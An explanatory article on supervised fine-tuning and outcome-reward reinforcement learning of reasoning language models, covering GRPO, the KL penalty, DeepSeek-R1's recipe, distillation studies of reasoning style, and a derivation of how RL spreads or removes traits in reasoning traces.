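# What happens to an imitated reasoning style when a language model is then trained by reinforcement on outcomes

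## Two ways to train a reasoning model: imitation and outcome reward

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. To count the primes below 50, it may write several hundred words of listing, checking and re-counting before answering 15. Developers usually train such a model in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce worked solutions written by a person, a program or another model. In the second, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own solutions, and a program rewards the ones that end in the right answer.

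SFT trains a model to match the wording of example reasoning, word by word. In the simplest form of RL, the reward depends only on the final answer. A model can therefore start RL with a reasoning style, including its length, stock phrases and habit of checking, that the reward does not measure.

A few terms first. Models read and write text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next; software draws one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. RL researchers use the word policy for any rule that picks actions. Here the actions are tokens, so the policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over the responses it could give to a prompt:

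$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The prompt is $x$, the response is $y$, its $t$-th token is $y_t$, and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The part of the response before the final answer is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Imitation and outcome-reward training both come after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Both change the pretrained model by making some responses more probable and others less probable.

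### Imitation

For SFT the developer supplies questions together with finished responses. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, split each response into a trace $r$ and an answer $a$, so that $y = [r; a]$, and give the standard loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

$$\ell_\theta(x,y) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

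The loss for one demonstration is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave each token, given the demonstration up to that point. The overall loss is the average of these sums over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of demonstrations. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

Suppose a demonstration trace about the primes contains "Wait" at a point where the model gave it a probability of 0.01, and ends in "15", which the model gave a probability of 0.9. Nearly all of the loss from those two tokens comes from "Wait", because the formula doesn't account for whether a token matters to the solution.

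Traces are also long. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the paper describing the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model of the same name, reports SFT data with about 395,000 mathematical examples, averaging about 6,100 tokens each. The answer to a contest problem takes up a handful of those tokens, so almost everything that SFT scores is the reasoning that leads to it. If the demonstrations come from a stronger model, the procedure is called distillation, and the stronger model is called the teacher.

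### Outcome reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only a question and a way to check the answer, not a worked solution. A program checks a maths answer by comparing the final number with the known one, and checks code by running it against hidden tests. Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of their RL data because it was too hard to determine whether a proof was correct, which suggests that the method is hard to apply where answers can't be checked reliably.

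Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, use the typical reward:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer in } y \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Leaving aside a penalty term for the moment, the RLVR objective is the expected value of that reward, which training pushes up:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

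This is just the share of training questions that the model can expect to get right. Compare it with the SFT loss. There the expectation ran over somebody else's text; here it runs over responses that the model itself samples. And the trace has dropped out. Two responses that end in "15" earn the same reward whether the working took forty words or four thousand, and whether it was tidy, rambling or full of apologies. SFT scores every word of the trace. RLVR scores none of them. (Outcome-only RL is the wider name for any RL whose reward depends on the final result and never on how the reasoning is written.)

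Outcome reward changes the trace as well as the answer. The training algorithm can make an answer more probable only by changing the probabilities of tokens, and most of those tokens belong to the trace that leads to the answer.

### One step of GRPO

The algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One step goes like this. The current model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same question. The checker gives each response $i$ a reward $r_i$. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, and the result is the response's advantage:

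$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the response then gets that same advantage. The update raises the probability of each token in its context if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

If a group of four responses to the question about primes contains two correct ones, the mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5.

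| Trace | Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the primes, writes "Wait", lists them again | 15 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Lists the primes once | 15 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Lists the primes, with 1 among them | 16 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Lists the primes, without 2 | 14 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

In the top row, the word "Wait" and the whole second listing get the same +1 as the first listing, whether the second listing caught an error or only took up space. In the bottom row, the fourteen primes that the model listed correctly get −1 along with the omission. Training on many questions makes up for this crudeness, since tokens that help should turn up more often in correct responses than in wrong ones.

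A response's advantage depends on how the other responses in its group score. If one response in four is correct, it gets about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58. If three are correct, each of them gets about +0.58 and the single failure gets about −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This is one reason developers sample many responses to each question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert's textbook, notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than related methods because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the rest of its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first of the R1 models, used 16.

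The algorithm clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability so that no single batch can move the policy very far. The original version also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, which has side effects on response length.

*DeepSeekMath* also writes SFT and GRPO in a common form. In both, the update is a sum over tokens, where each term is the direction that makes that token more probable, multiplied by a weight. In SFT the text is a demonstration and the weight is always 1. In GRPO the text is the model's own and the weight comes from the reward, so it can be large, small or negative. Loosely speaking, the RL stage trains the model to imitate its own successes and move away from its failures. GRPO can therefore act directly only on what the model happens to write, and a phrase that never appears in the samples gets no weight.

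### The KL penalty

Many developers add a second term to the objective, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

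The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken at the end of SFT. The penalty grows as the policy writes more text that the reference model would rarely have written. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

The KL penalty can still carry the wording of the demonstrations into the second stage's objective. Suppose that after SFT the reference model writes "Wait" four times out of five at a certain point in a solution, and that the policy has stopped writing it there. The divergence at that point is $\log(1/0.2)$, about 1.6. The resulting penalty is 0.064 with the coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.0016 with the coefficient of 0.001 in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

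The penalty for departing from the reference model can therefore be very weak, and the reference model itself can change. Guo and colleagues replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps, reasoning that over thousands of steps a policy may need to move far from where it began. After each replacement, the policy is no longer penalized for the style it has reached by then, so this kind of penalty slows drift but does not keep the model close to its demonstrations.

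### DeepSeek-R1 and its relatives

Training by SFT and then RL is older than reasoning models. OpenAI used that order for InstructGPT in 2022, with rewards from a second model trained on human preferences. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and several related models, which together cover the three cases relevant here: RL without imitation, imitation followed by RL, and imitation alone.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without imitation. It applied GRPO directly to its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with equally weighted rewards for correct answers and for putting the trace and the answer inside the right tags. Guo and colleagues skipped SFT because they argue that human-written solutions often leave out reflection and verification, so a model that copies them may explore less well. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6%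 to 77.9% during training, though its traces were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English.

"No imitation" needs a qualification, because the base model had probably already seen plenty of written reasoning. Its pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues partly address this by running the same kind of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on the same contest, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. RL from a base model therefore seems to work without o1-style text in the pretraining data, although 22.3% is far below 77.9% and the models differ greatly in size.

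R1 itself is the two-stage case, and the recipe is worth following closely. DeepSeek collected thousands of reasoning prompts, had R1-Zero write several traces for each, and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more in the same manner, and people checked the output. These "cold-start" demonstrations went into a first round of SFT. Then came RL on reasoning tasks, a second and much bigger round of SFT on about 800,000 examples, and a final round of RL that mixed reasoning with general requests. DeepSeek tested the model at each point:

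| Model | Training | AIME 2024 (%) | IF-Eval, a test of following instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| R1, first checkpoint | SFT on cold-start traces | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| R1, second checkpoint | the same, then RL on reasoning tasks | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| R1, third checkpoint | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1, final | the same, then RL on mixed tasks | 79.8 | 83.3 |

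Between the first checkpoint and the second, RL on reasoning tasks raised accuracy on the contest by 15 points. It raised the instruction-following score (IF-Eval) by only 0.3, so a skill that the reward hardly targeted stayed about where SFT had left it. But IF-Eval measures final responses, not the style of the traces.

DeepSeek produced the third checkpoint by running the second round of SFT on the original pretrained model, which discarded the parameter changes from the first round of RL. That RL affected the third checkpoint only through the training text, because most of the 800,000 examples were correct responses that the second checkpoint had written. DeepSeek had filtered out responses with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the trace.

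R1 is a poor test of whether an imitated style survives RL, partly because its RL did not reward outcomes alone. The first round included a bonus for keeping to one language, and the last used reward models trained on judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. R1's pronouns are still suggestive. The annotators wrote in the first person because DeepSeek believed that users prefer it, and the finished R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tends to write "we" or avoid pronouns. Answer checkers do not reward the choice of pronoun. But the second round of SFT may have taught the habit again, so the finished model cannot show that the habit survived RL.

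DeepSeek trained its distilled models by imitation alone, fine-tuning six smaller open models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 examples. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, while a model of the same size that went through more than 10,000 steps of RL without demonstrations solved 47.0%. Guo and colleagues expected that adding RL would improve the distilled models substantially, but left that to other researchers.

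### The recipe in 2026

SFT followed by RL remains the usual order. Yu and colleagues write that developers rarely use SFT alone and that it typically prepares a model for RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, call pretraining, SFT on reasoning traces and RL with verifiable rewards the standard pipeline, and reproduce it on a small scale with models that play chess. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT followed by four stages of RL, the first three almost entirely on problems with checkable answers. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each field, such as mathematics or coding, using SFT followed by GRPO, then merged the experts into one model through a further round of distillation.

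Not every model is trained with SFT and then RL. In the *K2-Horizon* family of open models (2026), three models received SFT after RL and two received no RL. SFT also doesn't always help the RL that follows. Yu and colleagues cite work on models that handle both images and text, in which SFT helped weak base models and harmed strong ones. But models usually imitate traces first and are then rewarded for answers, which leaves open what happens to a trait that SFT scores at every occurrence and RL does not score at all. R1's "I" is a small example. SFT raised the probability of that pronoun wherever the annotators had put it, but the answer checker gives the same reward whether a trace uses "I", "we" or neither.

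## What a model picks up from demonstration traces

R1's use of "I" is plainly a matter of style, but other traits are harder to classify. When a model writes "Wait, let me check", the phrase may be a verbal habit, like the pronoun, or it may begin a check that changes the answer. Rewarding correct answers creates an incentive for the check but not for the habit.

Demonstrations can teach a model surface style, reasoning behaviours, content and dispositions. Surface style is wording, tone, length and layout that could change without changing the steps of the reasoning, such as "Wait" where another writer would put "However". A reasoning behaviour is a step that helps solve the problem, such as dividing 49 by 7 to see whether it is prime. Content is what the steps state, including numbers, facts, intermediate results and the final answer. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain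 way across situations, such as refusing to help with serious harm. A single trace can't show that a model has a disposition. A model that checks its results on contest problems shows a reasoning behaviour, but it has a disposition to check only if it also checks when it writes code or summarizes a contract.

### Real checks and idle ones

Suppose a model has counted 16 primes below 50 and then writes "Wait, let me check". If it goes back through the list, notices that 1 is not prime, and answers 15, that rechecking is a reasoning behaviour, whatever words introduce it.

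The same phrase can introduce a repetition. *Style over Substance* (Lippmann and Yang, 2025) reproduces a reasoning model's trace about a juggler with 16 balls, half of which are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. The model halves 16 to get 8, then halves 8 to get 4. It then writes that it will double-check, writes "Wait", repeats the same two steps, gets 4 again, and goes on to picture the balls.

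A model can also write a check that has no effect on its answer because it has already chosen one. One way to test for this is to alter the check and see whether the answer changes. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) gives an example in which the model Nemotron3-Nano wrote a verification step in a trigonometry problem, and altering the step changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion.

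*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer after each step, and examined 1,704 steps, in 314 solutions, that came after the model had in effect settled on an answer. The answer never changed during those steps, and 90.1% of them moved its probability by less than 0.001. The paper argues that real checks would have overturned at least a few answers. That argument is reasonable for the whole set, but it can't show whether any single step was a real check, because a real check that passes also leaves the answer unchanged.

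### Distilled models sound like their teachers

Distillation transfers surface style effectively, even from few examples. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on 920 past AIME problems, each with one trace from R1, including the roughly 15% of traces that had wrong answers. They compared the distilled model with the base model and with three models that other teams had trained from the same base using only RL, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems.

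The comparison of styles used word counts from solutions to the 2024 AIME. The words fell into three groups: hesitations and conversational words ("wait", "hmm", "maybe"), logical connectors ("but", "alternatively") and the vocabulary of written mathematics ("denote", "simplify"). The distilled model used hesitations and connectors much as R1 does. DAPO-32B, the most accurate of the RL-only models on that contest, almost never used "wait" or "maybe". Its solutions resembled the base model's: formal and step by step, with little reconsideration. RL had changed how often some mathematical words appeared but had hardly increased the use of words that the base model seldom used, presumably because they rarely appeared in the samples.

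The distilled model also scored higher on the contest, at 61.2% against 50.6% for DAPO-32B and 16.8% for the base model. This doesn't show that the style helped, because R1's traces also contained mathematics from a much larger model, and the distilled model wrote about 14,000 tokens per solution, compared with 8,000 for DAPO-32B.

Hu and colleagues blocked the distilled model from writing "wait", "perhaps", "alternatively", "but" and similar words. Accuracy fell to 50.3% on the AIME, and from 93.8% to 91.7% on MATH500, a set of easier problems. In the AIME solutions, GPT-4o counted fewer attempts at a new approach (down from 7.9 to 4.4 per solution) and fewer moments of self-monitoring (down from 7.6 to 4.6). Both counts were still higher than those of the RL-only models. In one solution the model switched to Chinese and continued to doubt its result, so the behaviour persisted without its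 usual English words. However, the ban also removes "but" and "me" from ordinary sentences, and the resulting awkward text could lower accuracy by itself.

### Damaging the traces before training

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) made altered versions of a set of 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. Some versions had random digits or no reasoning keywords such as "wait" and "but". For others, the researchers cut each trace into steps, then shuffled the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other problems. Another set consisted of traces that ended in wrong answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each set and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

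| Training traces | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the model before fine-tuning) | 56.7 |
| Unaltered | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0 |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 |
| 67% of steps replaced from other problems | 52.0 |

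Training on traces with 70% of the digits randomized still gave more than half of the improvement. Shuffling two-thirds of the steps removed nearly all of it, and deleting or replacing that many left the model worse than before training.

Models trained on damaged traces picked up the style of reasoning without the behaviour. The model trained on shuffled traces began more than 92% of its responses with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The model trained on traces with foreign steps would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1". The model trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted wrote nine times as much as before training and used 45 times as many keywords (though it had used almost none before), and its accuracy fell.

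The row for random digits probably shows that SFT tolerates noisy content as long as the correct pattern is still detectable, rather than that content doesn't matter. If 70% of digits are random, the right digit still appears about 37% of the time, counting random replacements that happen to be right, and each wrong digit appears about 7% of the time. The right digit is still by far the best guess, so a model trained on such text can continue to calculate. If all digits are random, every digit is equally likely and the model can't learn arithmetic from them, which would explain the drop to 2.7%. A later test with less noise is consistent with this reading. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrupted between 5% and 20% of the reasoning steps in training data for Qwen3-4B and found no significant loss of accuracy.

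The small differences in the table deserve little weight, because each figure comes from a single training run and one of the four benchmarks has only 30 problems. Removing 20% of the keywords lowered the average to 62.3%, slightly further than removing all of them did. At 33%, damage to the structure lowered performance no more than damage to the content, and the contrast appears only when the structural damage is heavy. The peer-reviewed version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), dropped the preprint's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!" In it, Li and colleagues add that their conclusions may not hold for large-scale distillation and that they did not compare the results with behaviour learned through RL.

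The order of steps seems to matter more for learning to write a trace than for using one. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that reasoning models can extract the answer from a trace in their input even when steps are missing and shuffled. A model reading a finished trace has access to all of it, but a model writing one has only the steps so far, and shuffled demonstrations train it to write steps before the ones that support them.

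Li and colleagues found little harm from removing keywords such as "wait" before training, when their model could still learn to change direction without them. Hu and colleagues found clear harm from blocking the words after their model had learned to use them. The most likely explanation is that a trained model comes to rely on "wait" as a cue, and that another cue would have served as well.

### Can a weaker teacher supply the style?

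Lippmann and Yang tried to separate the manner of a reasoning model from its ability. They analysed about 17,000 successful traces and found recurring stages (framing the problem, exploring, verifying, drawing the results together) with stock phrases at the turns between them. They then instructed GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, to write solutions in that manner, and fine-tuned three models on about 18,000 of them. For comparison, they trained the same models on R1's traces, on the GPT-4o traces altered to reach wrong answers, and on questions and answers with no traces at all. The scores are for MATH500, in percent:

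| Training text | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| Answers without traces | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o in R1's manner, wrong answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o in R1's manner, correct answers | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| R1 | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |

The imitation traces gave the two smaller models most of the benefit of real R1 traces, and the largest model about half. After training on them, the largest model scored 46.7% on the 2024 AIME. Its teacher, GPT-4o, scored 16.7% when given the same instructions, so the student must have gained something other than GPT-4o's skill at contest mathematics.

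But that something was more than surface style, because the instructions told GPT-4o to test intermediate results, weigh alternatives and backtrack as much as possible, which are reasoning behaviours. The experiment also had no control using ordinary GPT-4o solutions to the same questions, so we can't tell how much the style of reasoning added to the effect of 18,000 worked examples. Lippmann and Yang say they do not claim that style alone improves reasoning, since the reasoning is correct until the end even in the traces with wrong answers.

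Wrong answers did more harm here than in the experiment by Li and colleagues. They lowered the smallest model's score on MATH500 by 16 points, and the largest model's by 3 points on MATH500 and 20 on the AIME. The harm evidently varies with the student and the test, which matters when researchers prime a model with wrong solutions before RL. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues are more sceptical about small models generally, and argue that SFT teaches them to imitate format more than to understand mathematics.

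Demonstration traces may teach a model new knowledge as well as reasoning patterns. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) distilled a small model using only questions it could already answer correctly at least occasionally. Its accuracy rose, but it could not solve a wider range of questions when given many attempts. DeepSeek's distilled model, trained on 800,000 examples, improved on both measures. Kim and colleagues conclude that the first model had picked up reasoning patterns and the second had also picked up knowledge, though the two models also differed greatly in how much data they were trained on.

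### Which parts are worth copying

A student model can do without much of a long trace. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, removed the middle of each trace, where repeated checks and detours tend to collect, and kept the beginning and end. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 of these shortened traces averaged 75.2% accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 73.5% when trained on full traces and 71.8% when trained on only the endings. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on up to 100,000 traces, removing the middle raised accuracy from 65.8% to 67.5%.

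This seems to clash with Li and colleagues' finding that deleting steps does harm, but the deletions differ. A single gap in the middle leaves two connected stretches of reasoning, while scattered deletions break connections throughout the trace. When Hwang and colleagues kept a random selection of steps, accuracy fell to 70.9%. The average was lowest, at 60.1%, when they had Claude Sonnet condense the traces. They suspect that the rewriting disrupted both the word patterns and the underlying structure.

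They also tried the idea in GRPO, leaving the middle fifth of each response out of the update. The average rose from 25.8% to 34.5% for a small base model and from 51.2% to 52.4% for a post-trained version.

Traces that are judged to be of higher quality can also be worse training data. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that solutions polished by a stronger model received higher quality scores than a small model's own solutions, but training on them made the small model perform worse. The paper's explanation is that the stronger model's style was harder to learn, even where its logic was better. A LessWrong post, *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, similarly argues that when RL has trained a model to reason well in its own style, imitating another model pushes it into a style in which it reasons poorly. In the post's example, Qwen models stopped laying out their mathematics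 in their usual format after training on text from a Llama model that rarely used it.

If style matters this much to a student model, a developer could protect a model from copying by changing the style of its traces. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes removing the self-talk and placing each intermediate conclusion before the reasoning that supports it. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) includes a style in which the model deliberately gives a wrong answer, retracts it and then solves the problem, so the self-correction is purely stylistic.

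### How researchers measure style

Keyword counts are easy to run and repeat, but they count the juggler's second halving as a check and miss a recalculation that no keyword announces or a doubt expressed in Chinese. Kim and colleagues found that they can also miss differences in how well responses work as training data. Training a base model on correct responses from its RL-trained version raised its test accuracy from 62.6% to 74.2%, while training it on its own correct responses raised it only to 63.4%. Yet the RL-trained model's responses were neither noticeably longer nor richer in words like "wait".

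A judge model can take context into account, but its counts depend on its instructions. The judge in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a step as reflection only if the step refers explicitly to the model's own reasoning, so plain calculation never counts, even when it tests an earlier result. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) lists "Therefore, the answer is correct" as a sign of verification, although a model can write that without verifying anything. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) labels restatement separately, which would help with the juggler. But it reserves "reflection" for comments that a reader could delete without leaving a gap in the argument, which is nearly the opposite of what the word means in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. Reflection counts from different studies therefore can't be compared.

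*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled model give each sentence the distilled model writes, in the same context, instead of using word lists. A sentence that is probable under the teacher and improbable under the original student probably came from the teacher. Other sentences were available to both, and distillation either made them more probable or had little effect on them. This method can detect inheritance on problems outside the training data. It doesn't show whether a sentence helps the model reach its answer, and the original student may have been able to write even a sentence attributed to the teacher.

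*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* uses a crosscoder, a tool that finds features in the internal activity of two models at once, to compare Qwen models with their fine-tuned versions. Some features correspond to self-correction and verifying computations, and the distilled models represent reasoning differently from their base models. These features don't depend on the choice of words, but someone still has to decide what each one means.

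### What RL starts from

After SFT on long traces, a model starts RL with habits it barely had before. The model that Li and colleagues trained on unaltered traces used about 261 reasoning keywords per AIME solution, while the original model used none. Its responses averaged about 4,000 tokens on MATH500 and 16,000 on the AIME, so it did write more on harder problems. Its response length may still track difficulty less closely than its teacher's does. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, a study of 14 models, found that the length of the teachers' reasoning correlated fairly well with human difficulty (0.64), and that distilled students copied the length but lost much of that correlation.

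The model also brings real reasoning behaviours to reinforcement training, but only if the demonstrations were coherent enough to teach them. It may bring little new knowledge if there were few demonstrations. These experiments mostly don't test dispositions, since contest problems seldom raise questions of honesty or harm. Developers can also teach values through other material, such as documents about how a model should behave.

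Hu and colleagues expect distilled models to be better starting points for RL because more varied attempts leave more for training to reinforce, but they did not test this. The checks in the model's samples may all begin with "Wait", but some catch errors, some repeat a settled step, and some only embellish a finished answer.

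## Why outcome reward keeps, spreads or removes a trait

Suppose that after SFT a model double-checks in 20% of its responses to some question. Its answer is correct in 60% of the responses that include a double-check and 50% of those that don't. RL will tend to make double-checking more common, and a short calculation gives an idea of how fast and how far. The calculation works for any trait that a response either has or lacks, including a pronoun or a stock phrase.

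### The push on a trait

Let $p$ be the share of responses with the trait, $a$ the success rate of those responses, and $b$ the success rate of the others. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the expected reward is

$$J = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Training changes $p$ only by changing the model's parameters. The simplest assumption is that a single parameter $z$ controls the trait, and that $z$ is its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. When $z$ rises slightly, $p$ rises $p(1-p)$ times as much, so

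$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = \frac{dp}{dz}\,(a-b) = p(1-p)(a-b)$$

This is the expected policy gradient, the average push that RL gives to the log-odds of the trait. In the example it is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. Its sign depends only on $a-b$, so RL tends to spread a trait that helps and remove one that hurts, and it gives no average push to a trait unrelated to success. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when half the responses have the trait and close to zero when nearly all or nearly none do, because the push comes from comparing responses that have the trait with responses that don't.

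The derivation holds $a$ and $b$ fixed and applies to one question at a time. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the reward, about 0.5 here, which doubles the push to 0.032 without changing its sign.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same formula for GRPO, with "the answer is wrong" as the trait. They tested it by corrupting the checker while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python. As the formula predicts, accuracy rose when the checker accepted a larger share of correct programs than of wrong ones, and fell when it accepted a smaller share. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model from the company Reflection, gives a practical example of why responses must differ for comparison. Training on a question teaches the model to decline to answer only if some of its sampled responses decline and others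 are wrong.

### How far a trait spreads

If nothing opposes the push, a useful trait in this model eventually appears in every response. The KL penalty gives it a stopping point. Assume first that the policy can change nothing except how often it uses the trait, which starts at frequency $p_0$. Training then maximizes

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b - \beta\left[p\log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

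Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{(a-b)/\beta}$$

The starting odds in the example are 0.25. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential factor is about 2.7, which raises the odds to 0.68 and $p$ to about 0.40. With $\beta = 0.02$, the factor is about 148 and $p$ rises to about 0.97. A ten-point advantage can therefore make a minority habit nearly universal if the penalty is weak.

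But a real model has other ways to improve. It can get better at the mathematics, for instance. Assume now the opposite extreme, in which the policy can adjust the probability of every individual response and so can learn exactly which ones are correct. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Every correct response gains the same factor $e^{1/\beta}$ over every wrong one, whether or not it has the trait. Adding up the responses with the trait and those without it gives

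$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\cdot\frac{a\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - a}{b\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - b} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\cdot\frac{a}{b} \quad \text{as } \beta \to 0$$

The odds rise only from 0.25 to 0.30, and $p$ ends at about 0.23. Of 100 responses from the starting model, 12 are correct and have the trait, 40 are correct and lack it, and 48 are wrong. Training removes the 48 wrong responses, so 12 of the remaining 52 have the trait.

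The table gives the end points for this trait and three others.

| Trait | Starting frequency | Success with / without it | Policy can change only the trait, β = 0.1 | Same, β = 0.02 | Policy can change every response, β near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 20% | 60% / 50% | 40% | 97% | 23% |
| No effect | 20% | 50% / 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Costly | 20% | 40% / 50% | 8% | 0.2% | 17% |
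| Useful but rare | 0.1% | 60% / 50% | 0.3% | 13% | 0.1% |

When the penalty is weak, the trait almost disappears if dropping it is the only way to succeed more often, but it survives in one response out of six if the model can learn to answer correctly while keeping it. Real training falls between these extremes, since a model has to answer questions it hasn't seen and can't learn the correct responses one by one. A useful habit should therefore spread furthest on problems that the model has trouble learning to solve any other way.

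### Why demonstrations matter

A trait that starts in one response per thousand gets a push of about 0.0001, 160 times weaker than at 20%. Even if the trait is the only thing the policy can change and the weaker penalty applies, it ends at 13%. Sampling makes it even harder for the trait to spread. With 16 responses to a question, 97% of groups contain at least one response with the trait if its frequency is 20%, but only 1.6% do if its frequency is 0.1%. In the other groups, RL can't compare responses with and without the trait. If SFT first raises the trait to 20%, the same RL can raise it to 97%.

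This is the reasoning behind priming, a short round of SFT before RL meant to install chosen behaviours. Researchers have tested it with the number puzzle Countdown. Reflection used priming to teach Beam to admit when it doesn't know a fact. Beam rarely did so at first, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* states that the behaviour had to be present before RL could reinforce it. Reflection therefore fine-tuned Beam on a set in which about two-thirds of the responses declined to answer.

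How often a model answers correctly before RL doesn't determine how well RL will work, though. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) compares a base model with a version that had gone through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for it. Before RL, the two models had nearly the same pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. After RL, the base model averaged 51.9 on the benchmarks and the distilled model averaged 59.2. The paper points out that two models can have similar pass@k while solving different problems in different ways, and that the distilled model was closer to its teacher but still uncertain about many tokens, which left more alternatives for RL to reinforce.

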